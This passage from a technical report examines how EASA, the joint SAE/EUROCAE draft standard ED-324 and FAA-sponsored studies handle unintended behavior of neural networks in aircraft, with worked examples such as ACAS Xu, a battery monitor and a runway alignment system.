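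EASA sends optimizations that affect a model's behavior back to the learning phase, where the usual verification covers them. During implementation, it allows only optimizations that leave behavior and performance unchanged within set tolerances. The distinction is unclear for quantization. EASA gives it as an example of an optimization that may affect behavior, but lists the choice of a fixed-point number format among those allowed during implementation. Converting a network to fixed-point numbers usually involves quantizing it, so the applicant's tolerances largely determine which phase the change belongs in.

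A proof can still hold after the conversion if its margin is larger than the error the conversion introduces. Suppose the aircraft's computer stores each of the two-input network's three constants, 2, −1 and −0.5, with an error of up to 0.01. With inputs of at most 1.1, the output shifts by no more than 0.01 × (1.1 + 1.1 + 1) = 0.032. The original proof for disturbances of 0.1 gave a lowest output of 0.2, so the output remains positive. For disturbances of 0.16, the lowest output was only 0.02, at the point (0.84, 1.16). The storage error can shift the output there by up to 0.03, which is enough to reverse the turn, so that proof needs to be repeated for the converted network.

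IMP-06 requires the applicant to verify that no transformation has adversely altered the model's properties. EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal ones. This is a stronger statement than it makes about formal methods under LM-13. The applicant must also assess differences between the computers used for training and verification, including any in their mathematical libraries.

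In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the main track twice, first strictly and then with a tolerance of one millionth, which let them accept more counterexamples. With the tolerance, the number of wrong or unsupported results rose from 7 to 58, excluding those from SobolBox, a program that relies on sampling. The properties in question held or failed by such small margins that the answer could depend on the hardware.

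IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat the stability and robustness checks on the inference model, but for robustness EASA omits the adversarial cases listed for the trained model. If quantization creates a new weakness that only an adversarial input would reveal, the applicant may have to find it through IMP-06. Rerunning the earlier adversarial inputs would take little effort, but finding inputs that fool only the inference model would require a new search.

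### Stable mistakes

A model can be stable even when its answers are wrong. Suppose the sign detector's developers prove that no change of up to 2% in any color value alters its answer for a picture of a red billboard. If that answer is "stop sign", they have proved that the detector will keep making the mistake when sensor noise stays within that range. The proof would still count in the detector's favor under LM-12. An avoidance network that never turns would also be more stable than any useful one.

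Tests in adverse conditions can catch some stable mistakes because testers compare the output with the correct answer, but the tests cover only the cases testers think to include. EASA suggests using formal methods to search for adversarial inputs and then retraining the model on them. Engineers usually start such a search from a picture the detector gets right and look for a small change that makes the detector wrong, so they could easily miss a mistake on a picture very different from any test picture.

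Formal verification can expose stable mistakes if engineers state the correct behavior. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev did this by specifying which way the airplane should turn in each encounter. Clavière's method goes further by establishing a limit on the error at every input, which rules out any larger deviation from the intended function, including ones nobody thought of. Cofer argues that applicants may be able to show that a simple network has no unintended functionality if it replaces an existing calculation to save memory or time, but he judges that complex networks cannot yet meet the objectives. The sign detector has no existing calculation to serve as a reference, so engineers cannot state the property that would expose the billboard mistake.

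## What do the joint SAE and EUROCAE documents ask for?

SAE and EUROCAE have been jointly writing an aviation industry standard for trained models since 2019, while EASA develops its own objectives. The standard was still a draft at the beginning of December 2026. The drafters have settled on a development process much like EASA's, and they aim to limit unintended behavior, which is a weaker goal than showing that there is none. Committee members came closest to the stronger goal in an exercise with a collision-avoidance network, whose outputs they could compare with a table of correct answers.

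### Who writes the standard, and who has to accept it

SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 working group write their documents together. Their members come from industry, aviation authorities and universities. EUROCAE's web page *WG-114* lists Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as the working group's chairs. SAE Update (2024) reported that about 40 people attended the December 2023 plenary in Brazil in person and more than 100 joined online.

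SAE's committee votes on a draft. EUROCAE holds an open consultation, where outsiders can register and comment, and its council must approve publication. The published standard has no regulatory force until an authority recognizes it, as the FAA and EASA did with DO-178C.

EASA can recognize a EUROCAE document within a year of its publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the example of ED-321, a guide to endurance testing for electric and hybrid propulsion. EUROCAE published it in early 2024, and EASA acknowledged it as a proposed means of compliance about ten months later. EASA's first rulemaking proposal on AI refers to the draft AI standard, but that mention alone doesn't allow an applicant to rely on the draft.

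### The concerns the committee started from

The committee first examined why the existing standards don't work for machine learning. It published its findings on April 30, 2021, as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (SAE International, 2021; SAE AIR6988 and EUROCAE ER-022). According to AIN (2021), the document also includes a survey of AI techniques, proposed use cases and a plan for developing the future standard.

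*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) summarizes the committee's concerns about the existing standards. These standards cover whole systems (ARP4754 and its safety companion, ARP4761) and individual items within them (DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware), but none was designed for a component whose specification consists partly of data. The committee found that three familiar steps work poorly for such a component: writing down what it must do, producing a design that other people can read and audit, and tracing that design to the functions it serves.

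Two of the concerns deal with unintended behavior. The first is that a model may learn such behavior if its training data are incomplete, incorrect or unrepresentative. The second is that the behavior is harder to predict and detect with conventional validation and verification methods. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the second concern under the heading "Minimizing unintended behaviors", which is a more modest aim than the one in DO-178C, confidence that such behaviors are absent.

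The committee's second publication is less useful to an applicant. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Taxonomy* (2024), numbered AIR6987 and ER-027, is a 25-page classification of AI techniques. SAE states that the document is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations.

### What is publicly known about the draft standard

The standard itself will be ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Neither body has published it, so public knowledge of its contents comes mainly from slides and from papers by committee members, all based on interim versions. The most detailed slides are SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which the committee presented to the FAA that August. They describe Draft 7 and carry a warning that its contents may change.

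According to the slides, the first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the model enters service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management, but an applicant can't use it for airborne items above assurance level C. It leaves out human factors and information security.

The committee treats the *ML constituent*, which contains one or more models and the data processing they need to run, "as a single entity for assurance purposes". A constituent can contain several items or be only part of one. If the airport sign detector prepared its pictures in software and ran its network on a separate chip, its constituent would contain two items. If both tasks were part of a larger navigation program, the constituent would be part of that program.

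Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a W-shaped process with much the same steps as EASA's. During *validation*, engineers check that the constituent's requirements and architecture are correct, complete and fit for purpose. During *verification*, they check the datasets, the descriptions of the data processing and the trained model against their requirements. Engineers then implement the constituent under DO-178C and DO-254 and check that the model still performs as it did after training.

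They can't establish this by checking each item separately. For example, the picture software and the chip might each meet their own requirements even though the software delivers colors in a different order from the one the network learned. The mismatch appears only when engineers run the two together.

Pagetti (2023), a contributor to the draft's section on implementation, presents a similar sequence, starting with the definition of the operational design domain (ODD). Her slide also pairs model verification with "mitigation means", which are ways to protect the system from the remaining errors.

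### Which model properties address unintended behavior?

The public descriptions are least specific about the properties a model must have. In the 2025 slides, the committee calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with performing at set thresholds and accepting some error. An account of the 2021 process lists functional, performance and robustness requirements for the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that learning assurance should give confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in development, and that the constituent meets its requirements at the required level of performance. Unlike EASA's definition, their summary doesn't mention generalization or robustness, but it is only one paragraph long, so the draft may still cover both.

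The slides mention unintended behaviors once, where they state that the standard uses "a systematic approach" to limit both these and development errors at the system level. The committee therefore credits the process as a whole and doesn't identify a model property that would give confidence that unintended behaviors are absent. Robustness tests and data checks should help for the same reasons as EASA's versions, and so should the restrictions on scope. A model that can't learn in service can't acquire new unintended behavior there, and the limit at level C keeps the consequences of any mistake less severe than hazardous.

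Because this aim applies "at the system level", an applicant could meet it with a model that sometimes gives an unintended output, as long as the rest of the system keeps that output from doing harm. But a performance threshold gives little protection against a rare output that nobody has noticed.

### Has the committee published it?

SAE and EUROCAE had not published their joint standard, ED-324, by the beginning of December 2026. The first SAE ballot ended on April 7, 2025, with about 1,800 comments. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*, the committee then completed Draft 7 at a meeting in Brussels. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to public comment from August 1 until mid-September. EUROCAE later reported extensive comments and strong agreement on the technical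 content.

SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026, but there appears to be no public announcement of its result. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the group still listed the standard as "Draft". At the start of December, EUROCAE's latest news did not include the standard's publication.

The target date has moved repeatedly:

| When the target was current | Planned publication |
|---|---|
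| June 2024 | Second quarter of 2025 |
| December 2024 | 2025 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| October 2026 | December 31, 2026 |

The companion report of use cases, AIR6994, is also late. The committee planned to publish it in the second quarter of 2026 to show how to apply the standard. EUROCAE now lists a draft called *Use Cases Considerations for ED-324* with a target date of June 30, 2027. It lists the same date for a report of supporting information and for an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. If these dates hold, the first applicants to use the standard will have no official examples for about six months.

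### The ACAS Xu exercise

Members have published their own examples. The most thorough concerns the neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The tables take up about four gigabytes, and the system reads them once a second. They list a penalty for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

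The networks don't reproduce the tables perfectly. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a program for verifying such networks, points out that even 1.5 million simulated encounters can't prove that faulty behaviors are absent. Bak and Tran's *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyzed how encounters develop when each turn changes the network's next input, and found an early version unsafe. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compared several networks with the tables and found that, in situations that require an avoidance maneuver, the networks gave the right advice only about 57% to 70% of the time.

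An average score can hide this problem because most situations are easy. When the other aircraft is more than 10,000 feet away, the tables' advice is "clear of conflict" in 95% of cases. A network that always gave this answer would score 95% at that range without ever advising a pilot to avoid another aircraft. When the other aircraft is less than 5,000 feet away, the same answer is right only 15% of the time.

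Two papers apply the committee's draft process to this problem. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) designed a system that uses a neural network where the network agrees with the tables, and an extract from the tables where it doesn't. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed reusable argument patterns for showing that such a system complies with the future standard. Some of them are active members of the committee, but they call their work a free interpretation of the draft.

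#### Comparing every output with the tables

Damour and colleagues trained and evaluated their networks on the whole dataset, with no separate test set, because the tables were the complete specification and the team wanted the networks to memorize them. Evaluating a network on its training data would normally be a serious mistake.

The tables give costs only at particular values of each input, such as certain distances and angles. A network also has to respond correctly between those values. The team therefore divided the input space into boxes, with a table entry at each corner, and required that

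decisions of the network in the box ⊆ decisions of the tables for the box

Any advice the network gives anywhere in the box must match the tables' advice for at least one corner. Suppose the tables advise weak left at five corners and strong left at the other three. The network may give either answer anywhere in the box, but if it advises weak right at even one point, the box fails.

The tables can reveal unintended outputs even if a tester doesn't suspect a particular mistake or think of an encounter that would trigger it, because any advice outside the permitted set counts as a failure. Earlier researchers checked ten chosen properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Damour and colleagues considered this insufficient for certification. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give wrong advice in a situation the properties didn't cover.

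The team first ran DeepPoly, which took about 15 minutes. DeepPoly is fast but can't resolve every box, because it calculates only outer limits on a network's outputs. The team then ran the slower programs Reluplex and Planet on the unresolved boxes, which took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. Most of the difficult boxes were in areas where the system orders an avoidance maneuver.

For every box that failed, the system stores the relevant part of the tables. The team calls these stored entries the *safety net*. In flight, a checking module works out which box the aircraft is in, then uses the stored entries if that box failed and the network otherwise. The records of the failed boxes took up less than a megabyte even for the worst network. The checking module and the safety net contain no machine learning, so developers can use ordinary DO-178C evidence for them.

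#### How much of the system this covers

The complete input space contains about 36.8 million boxes. To save time, Damour and colleagues fixed the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the other aircraft's at 414, which left 304,000 boxes, or one in 121. They say these speeds are usually the worst case. This is reasonable for trying out a method, but a certified system would need the proof for all speeds. At the same pace, one computer would take eight to ten months to check every box, though dividing the boxes among many computers would shorten this.

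In 87% of the boxes, the tables allow only one decision, and the system's output matches it exactly. In the others, the network can switch between permitted decisions at a different point than the tables would. The property the team checked is therefore slightly weaker than its claim that the system's outputs will be exactly the same as the tables'.

The method also depends on the tables being right. Damour and colleagues treat them as requirements because authorities have recognized the ACAS Xu standard that contains them. But their assurance case, which has about 120 elements, includes a *defeater* (a stated reason why a conclusion might be wrong) that agreement with the standardized data may not be enough. In response, the team developed simulation tests that compare how the new system and the original tables behave in operation.

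The network in this design may still contain unintended behavior, but the aircraft never acts on it in any region the proof covers. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the whole system, much as the committee's slides propose. To make that claim, the designers had to know the right answer everywhere and keep part of the old solution on board.

### Why most applications have no such table

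ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case because its network replaces something that already gives the correct answers. But Bezzecchi and colleagues also want machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. If engineers had a program that gave the right answer for every picture, they would have much less need for a network.

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) applies parts of the draft process to one of these harder tasks. Engineers can follow the same route, from the system through the ML constituent to software and hardware items, but their reference is a collection of labeled pictures. Each label gives the answer for one picture, not for the inputs that lie between two pictures. The ACAS Xu team could divide its input space into boxes because it had only five numerical inputs and knew the answer at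 every corner. The sign detector has far too many inputs for this, and most combinations of their values don't form a picture of anything.

People can usually tell whether a picture contains a stop sign, so their judgment is a reference of sorts. But engineers can consult it only one picture at a time, and they have to choose which pictures to show people.

### How the draft compares with EASA's objectives

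The draft and EASA's guidance have the same basic structure, and both leave the ordinary software and hardware standards in place for implementation. They differ mainly in scope:

| | EASA's guidance | Draft 7 of ED-324 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | An aviation authority | An industry committee that includes authorities |
| Unit of assurance | AI/ML constituent | ML constituent |
| Main type of learning | Supervised, before service; Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning | Supervised, before service; reinforcement learning to follow in a second issue |
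| Human factors | Included | Left to a separate report |
| Degree of automation | Sorts applications into levels by the human's role | Grades objectives by their effect on safety |

An applicant who used the finished standard in Europe would therefore still need other evidence for EASA's human factors objectives, including explanations for pilots and controllers.

Meeting some other guideline first may not save much work either. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines from aviation and other industries with the draft's learning assurance objectives. Only three covered more than half of those objectives. The comparison measures overlap with the draft, so a document with different requirements could score badly. The draft and the other documents have also changed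 since then.

### Standards first or applications first

Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast EASA's top-down approach to introducing machine learning into aviation with the FAA's bottom-up one. EASA publishes policy, terminology and objectives before it approves the first applications. The FAA agrees on the evidence for individual projects through *issue papers*, which record how an applicant will handle a novel certification question, and expects broader standards to follow. The difference isn't absolute, since EASA also handles early projects case by case.

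EASA worries mainly that the joint standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. It also wants the standard to keep addressing both aircraft and air traffic management, to cover the constituent from beginning to end, and to reflect a wide range of industry experience. The FAA objects to the standard's emphasis on the development process and would prefer an evaluation of the finished product. It expects applicants to write requirements for a model's precision, behavior, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and data completeness, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

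The FAA has a point about unintended behavior. A team can follow every step of a process and still train a detector that reacts to billboards, and only examining the detector itself will reveal this. But if there is no table to compare the finished product with, evaluating it is subject to the same limits of testing and proof as EASA's objectives are.

Bezzecchi and colleagues want the committee to finish the standard and both authorities to recognize it, as the authorities did with DO-178C, so that one approval would be valid everywhere. They also recommend joint pilot projects and making more use of the existing safety agreement between the United States and the European Union, under which each side can accept the other's findings. Without harmonization, they warn, companies may have to certify the same system twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft. All three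 work for manufacturers that would bear this cost, but the authorities would have to duplicate work too.

They propose that, until the two sides agree, authorities publish clear interim guidance for common uses and companies build their components in modules that can meet whichever side's requirement is stricter.

That is harder when the two sides use the same term differently. In the FAA's list, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, a model's behavior is intended when the input is inside its ODD and unintended when the input is outside it. By that definition, a sign detector that misclassifies a billboard as a stop sign on a clear day is showing intended behavior, while one that correctly recognizes a real sign in a snowstorm that the ODD excludes is showing unintended behavior. An applicant could therefore satisfy the FAA on this point by detecting and rejecting inputs from outside the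 ODD, without addressing errors like the misclassified billboard.

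## How have FAA studies handled unintended behavior?

Researchers working for the FAA have increasingly asked whether a trained model's unintended behavior can do harm, rather than whether the model has any. The change comes from the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for approving aircraft equipment that the FAA and NASA have been developing since 2015. Under this approach, an applicant can use a network that nobody fully understands, as long as the rest of the system catches its dangerous mistakes. But someone still has to identify what kinds of dangerous mistakes the network can make. A GE team that worked out a detailed argument under this approach proposed expert review as the evidence for that step.

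The FAA sponsors the studies and publishes them as research reports through its technical center. Each report carries a notice that it "does not constitute FAA policy". An applicant can use an argument from the reports but can't cite them as an accepted means of compliance.

### Systems that keep learning in flight

In an early study, *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) examined systems that change their behavior during operation, a harder case than frozen models. A flight controller that adjusts itself after damage is one such system. The study checked an example controller against DO-178C's objectives to find the ones it would have trouble meeting.

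Unintended functionality came up under several objectives. Reviewers would struggle to show by tracing that the software contains none, and testers would struggle to write enough robustness tests to expose it. The learned parameters can take infinitely many values, and structural coverage would not show whether the tests had covered them all. Testers also may not know what output to expect, because the right answer depends on what the system has learned so far.

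Freezing a model before it enters service removes this last difficulty, since testers then have one fixed function to examine, but it doesn't make structural coverage informative. Wilkinson and colleagues called for an equivalent of structural coverage for learned behavior and wrote that no such technique was known. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) mention a later attempt by Usman and colleagues, who developed coverage measures for neural networks but found that these did not reflect the diversity of the networks' behavior.

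Wilkinson and colleagues recommended moving much of the work to the system level. Designers would restrict each learned parameter to a known range, and the system would detect when a parameter left its range and switch to a fallback. Engineers would rely more on mathematical analysis and less on testing, although some of the necessary tools did not exist yet.

### Three properties in place of prescribed processes

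The Overarching Properties began at an FAA workshop in December 2015. When the group presented them publicly the following year, reactions ranged from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go", according to Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. The group finished the current version in April 2019. It consists of three properties that a product must have:

- *Intent*: the defined intended behavior, which is usually a set of requirements, correctly and completely records what the stakeholders want. This includes what the regulations and the safety assessment demand.
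- *Correctness*: the implementation is correct with respect to that record under foreseeable operating conditions, which include all known normal and abnormal ones.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behavior does not require "has no unacceptable impact". An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

Holloway, who works at NASA, explains the idea with an imaginary oracle named Quinn, who is never wrong. If Quinn says that a product has all three properties, an official can approve it without knowing how anyone built it. Without an oracle, the official needs to know that the three properties are sufficient and that the product has them. Holloway acknowledges that sufficiency is still an assumption. He adds that current practice can't establish with certainty that a product has the properties, except perhaps in impractically simple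 cases, so officials still need to know about the development process.

The group tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but European case studies in 2018 revealed deficiencies in those criteria. The group then turned to explicit arguments, in which an applicant states a claim and supports it with reasons and evidence.

Innocuity is less strict than DO-178C about harmless leftover code. Suppose the gear warning routine from the first section contained a forgotten line that wrote the height to a maintenance log. Under DO-178C, the developer should remove the line because it traces to no requirement, but under innocuity it could stay if the developer showed it had no unacceptable effect. The forgotten branch that silences the warning in mode 7 would still be unacceptable unless the developer showed mode 7 could never occur.

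But the developer has to find the branch before judging it, usually through tracing and structural coverage. Applicants may therefore still need DO-178C evidence to argue for innocuity. Graydon and Cronin used such evidence in a retrospective study of Safeguard, a level C system that keeps drones inside a permitted area. Paul and colleagues report that they reused existing DO-178C evidence for components such as the operating system.

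### When nobody can list the unrequired parts

Innocuity is harder to apply to the airport sign detector. The weights that make it label red billboards as stop signs also help it recognize real signs. An applicant could argue that every weight is needed to meet the requirements, so the network has no unrequired parts and innocuity holds automatically. The billboard mistake would then count against correctness, because the detector gives a wrong answer in foreseeable conditions. The applicant would have to look for such mistakes by testing, which may not find them all.

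Alternatively, an assessor could treat each behavior as a "part". Labeling billboards as stop signs would then be an unrequired part, and the applicant would have to show that it does no unacceptable harm. This reading is closer to the property's purpose, but nobody can list all the behaviors of a large network either.

The new wording does help if the applicant starts from the network's outputs. A sign detector can affect the rest of the aircraft in only a few ways: it can report a sign that isn't there, miss one, report the wrong type or position, or answer too late. These errors can have too many causes to list, but if the system can tolerate each error, the applicant doesn't need to know about causes such as the billboards. For example, a false stop sign may be harmless if the pilots are looking out of the window and can ignore it. The approach is much less useful if a wrong output is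 dangerous and nothing else on the aircraft can reveal the error.

### A battery monitor and a proof by contradiction

For their 2023 study, Paul and colleagues chose a low-risk example, a level D backup power supply that keeps the flight data recorder running for ten minutes after the aircraft loses power. One neural network estimates the battery's remaining charge, and another estimates how far it has aged. The monitor triggers a recharge when the charge drops to 30% and a maintenance request when the battery's health drops to 70%. If either estimate is too high, the battery may be unable to power the recorder in an emergency.

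The team built a separate argument for each Overarching Property. Each consists of a claim and several premises, all of which need evidence. In simplified form, the premises and the evidence proposed for level D are:

| Property | Premise | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A1. The requirements cover all stakeholder constraints | Review |
| Intent | A2. It is possible to verify the requirements | Review of the plans |
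| Intent | A3. The development data contain no malicious inputs | None; not applied at level D |
| Intent | A4. The design deals with abnormal inputs | Review of the design |
| Correctness | B1. Engineers developed the model from the intended data | None; not applied at level D |
| Correctness | B2. The data for the final verification represent the operating conditions | Review |
| Correctness | B3 and B4. The component meets its requirements | Test results |
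| Correctness | B5. The component handles abnormal inputs correctly | Robustness tests |
| Innocuity | C1. The safety assessment identifies every failure mode that could have an unacceptable impact | Review |
| Innocuity | C2. The requirements mitigate all the identified failure modes | Review |

Paul and colleagues couldn't identify the unrequired parts of a network, so they argued for innocuity by contradiction. If some part of the network could cause unacceptable harm, the safety assessment would have identified the failure mode involved (premise C1), and a requirement would mitigate it (premise C2). If the component, meaning the network and the software that screens its inputs, also has correctness, it meets that requirement and the harm can't occur. They conclude that "no unacceptable impact can occur", so no part of the component can cause one.

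The logic is sound, but C1 assumes much of what the applicant needs to show. An engineer who doesn't know about a harmful behavior may leave it out of the safety assessment, and a reviewer may not notice the omission. Paul and colleagues call the argument an "ad-hoc solution" for use until someone finds a principled way to identify a network's parts.

The more broadly the assessors describe the failure modes, the easier C1 is to support and the harder C2 becomes. If they write "the charge estimate is too high", the entry covers every cause, including ones nobody has thought of. But C2 then requires protection against every overestimate, which may take a second way of measuring the charge. If they instead write "the charge estimate is too high in a cold battery", engineers can mitigate the problem by collecting data from cold batteries, but the assessors cannot know whether they have listed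 all the other causes.

The team also acknowledged that B2 may be impossible to guarantee when operating conditions vary continuously. In the example, the team trained the charge network on data from one laboratory battery and checked it on three others, which is very little evidence about batteries in service. When Paul and colleagues drew the three arguments as assurance cases, they marked some goals as incomplete because they had not produced evidence for them.

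Looking for failure modes improved the design by leading the team to add requirements that prevent the network from making decisions when its inputs are likely to produce poor predictions, such as combinations outside the bounds of the training data. An unintended behavior that appears only in those conditions then can't do harm, even if nobody has discovered it. The requirements don't protect against mistakes on ordinary inputs.

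### Keeping an airplane on the runway

For the third phase of its research, the team chose a system whose failure could be far more dangerous. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an airplane toward the runway's centerline after touchdown. The team assumes that the system needs assurance level A because a failure could be catastrophic.

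The system has cameras on the nose and both wings, each connected to its own perception unit. In each unit, an input filter rejects abnormal pictures, and a neural network estimates the airplane's distance from the centerline and its heading relative to the runway. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Only one of the two scenarios includes a person who can override the autopilot.

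The team used an existing public network trained on pictures from a flight simulator. All the pictures show the same runway from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna. To keep the network small, its designers reduced each picture to an 8-by-16 grid of gray values, each the average of the 16 brightest pixels in its square. They used 179,327 pictures for training and 26,396 for testing.

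The test results show how much the conditions in the training data matter. A network trained only on morning pictures had about 45 times as much error at night as in the morning. The network in the study learned from morning, afternoon, overcast and night pictures together, but its error was still four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. (The error measure combines squared errors in distance and angle, so it can't be converted directly into meters.)

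#### Failures of the network and of the airplane

The safety assessment connects failures of the network to failures of the whole system:

| Where | Failure condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | Catastrophic |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | Catastrophic |
| Perception units together | No correction data from any unit | Catastrophic |
| Perception units together | Hazardously misleading correction data | Catastrophic |
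| Network | *Robustness failure*, such as an error caused by noise or a tilted picture | Incorrect estimates |
| Network | *Out-of-distribution input*, such as pictures from a recalibrated camera | The filter rejects the picture, so the network gives no estimate |

The team considered loss and malfunction of each function, but did not treat unintended function, the third kind of failure in Rushby's list, as a separate category. This is reasonable because the network produces only two numbers, so whatever it has learned, it can harm the airplane mainly by giving wrong numbers or none.

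Paul and colleagues say that their list of failure conditions is not exhaustive. It has no separate entry for a network that gives a wrong answer to an ordinary picture. They describe such an error as "acceptable" behavior for the model and not necessarily a failure, since no model is expected to be right all the time, but their definition makes it a failure condition if it can contribute to a failure at a higher level. Their definition would therefore cover a billboard mistake on a clear day if the mistake could endanger the airplane, unlike the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute to the FAA.

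#### Mitigating what the team identified

To address robustness failures, Paul and colleagues wrote a requirement that the training data include artificial variations covering "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. An engineer can check this by examining the data, but the requirement doesn't cover unknown variations, and meeting it doesn't show that the network learned to handle the known ones. The researchers describe the requirement as notional and leave its quality outside the scope of their study.

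The team could not write a similar requirement for wrong answers to ordinary pictures. A perception unit has no information about the runway beyond what its network learned in training, so it has no independent way to detect a wrong answer. They therefore changed premise C2 so that requirements on equipment that receives the network's output can also mitigate the network's failures.

For the runway system, this equipment is the flight management system, which must announce a failure when the estimates from all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The argument for innocuity only has to show that such requirements exist and are adequate. Engineers verify separately that the flight management system meets them, and can use DO-178C because that system is conventional software.

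### What a comparison of three cameras can catch

Suppose the airplane is exactly on the centerline, so the correct estimate is 0 meters. These invented readings show when the requirement would help:

| Nose | Left wing | Right wing | Failure announced after ten cycles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 3 m left | 5 m right | Yes |
| 0 m | 0 m | 4 m right | No; the two correct units agree |
| 0 m | 4 m right | 4 m right | No; the two wrong units agree |
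| 4 m right | 4 m right | 4 m right | No; all three agree on the wrong answer |

In the second case, the flight management system can ignore the odd reading if it follows the majority. In the third case, following the majority would make it steer the wrong way. In the last case, the comparison gives no sign of trouble.

The units are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer if their errors are independent. But three networks with the same design and similar training data may well make the same error. For example, if sunlight reflects from a long strip of water beside the centerline, all three could mistake the strip for the runway marking because the image processing favors bright pixels.

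Even rare mistakes shared by all three units could cause more trouble than all the independent ones. As a rough example, suppose each unit gives a dangerously wrong estimate in one landing out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, at least two units will be wrong in about three landings out of a million, and even then their estimates will often disagree. If 1% of each unit's errors come from a cause that affects all three, they will be wrong together in ten landings out of a million.

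Under Holloway's definition, a safety assessment has to evaluate potential common modes, which are single causes that defeat several units at once. An applicant with a real system would therefore have to address mistakes the units share. Paul and colleagues present the three units only as a simple example of downstream mitigation and say there are other ways to do it. Comparing against a different kind of sensor would probably catch more shared mistakes than using a third copy of the same network.

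A pilot can take over after the system announces a failure. If nobody can take over, detecting the failure only replaces incorrect steering with a loss of steering, which the assessment also classifies as catastrophic. The airplane would then need some other way to stay on the runway. It also keeps moving during the delay. At 60 knots, it travels about 31 meters in ten cycles if the system runs ten cycles per second, and about 310 meters if it runs one.

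### The premises that still lack support

The 2026 study makes a better argument than the 2023 one but offers little evidence that the runway network has innocuity. Paul and colleagues leave applicants to choose their own evidence for each premise. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that an assessment has identified all possible failure conditions of a non-deterministic system in a real environment. C1 therefore remains the weakest premise.

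They also list several questions without adequate answers. One is how to define an abnormal input so that the filter can reject it. For example, a picture of a reflection on a wet runway might have ordinary values in all 128 squares and still cause the network to make an error. Others are how to test efficiently whether data are representative, how to calculate a model's failure probability, and how to detect its failures in operation. EASA's objectives on data, generalization and monitoring address much the same problems.

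Some related work could give reviewers more information. Paul and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Späth and Daw that detects potential unintended behavior by analyzing points in the operating conditions that the model has not seen. An engineer could use this method to support C1, though finding nothing would not prove that the list is complete. In 2025, Späth and other colleagues applied the Overarching Properties to three machine learning systems and used defeaters, which are stated reasons for doubt, to expose uncertainty in the arguments.

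Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied the Overarching Properties to ADIMA, an automated peripheral detection system. Paul and colleagues describe the resulting arguments as bespoke, meaning written for that particular system. This is a strength of the properties, since an applicant can concentrate on how its own product could do harm. It also means more work for the authority, which can't judge every product against the same list.

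Daw and Holloway reject the criticism that the properties are too abstract to be practical, and the idea that they have to be compatible with checklists. The GE studies support them on the first point, because the team turned the properties into specific premises and requirements. The 2023 study gives them less support on the second, because the team used DO-178C's tables to decide which premises to apply at level D and what evidence to ask for. The team named this dependence as something to improve.

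### Flight tests with Daedalean

The FAA also worked with Daedalean, the company that helped EASA develop the W-shaped process in the CoDANN projects. The FAA released the resulting study, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, on May 23, 2022, according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. The study covers a visual landing system that uses neural networks to guide fixed-wing aircraft toward a runway. The system would assist the pilot and back up other navigation aids, such as GPS.

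One aim of Daedalean's joint research project with the FAA was to assess the W-shaped process, so that the results could inform FAA policy and industry standards. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system identified both runways it had been trained on and runways it had not. Identifying the unfamiliar runways is better evidence of generalization, because a network could recognize familiar ones by details of their surroundings. But neither result shows how often the system reports a runway where there is none, such as on a taxiway or a straight road, so engineers would have to test for that separately.

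Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* reported that the research was expected to help shape certification requirements. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an industry research cooperative, had already published *AFE 87 – Machine Learning* (2020), which recommends how to develop assurance guidelines and certification methods for safety-critical uses.

### The FAA's own position

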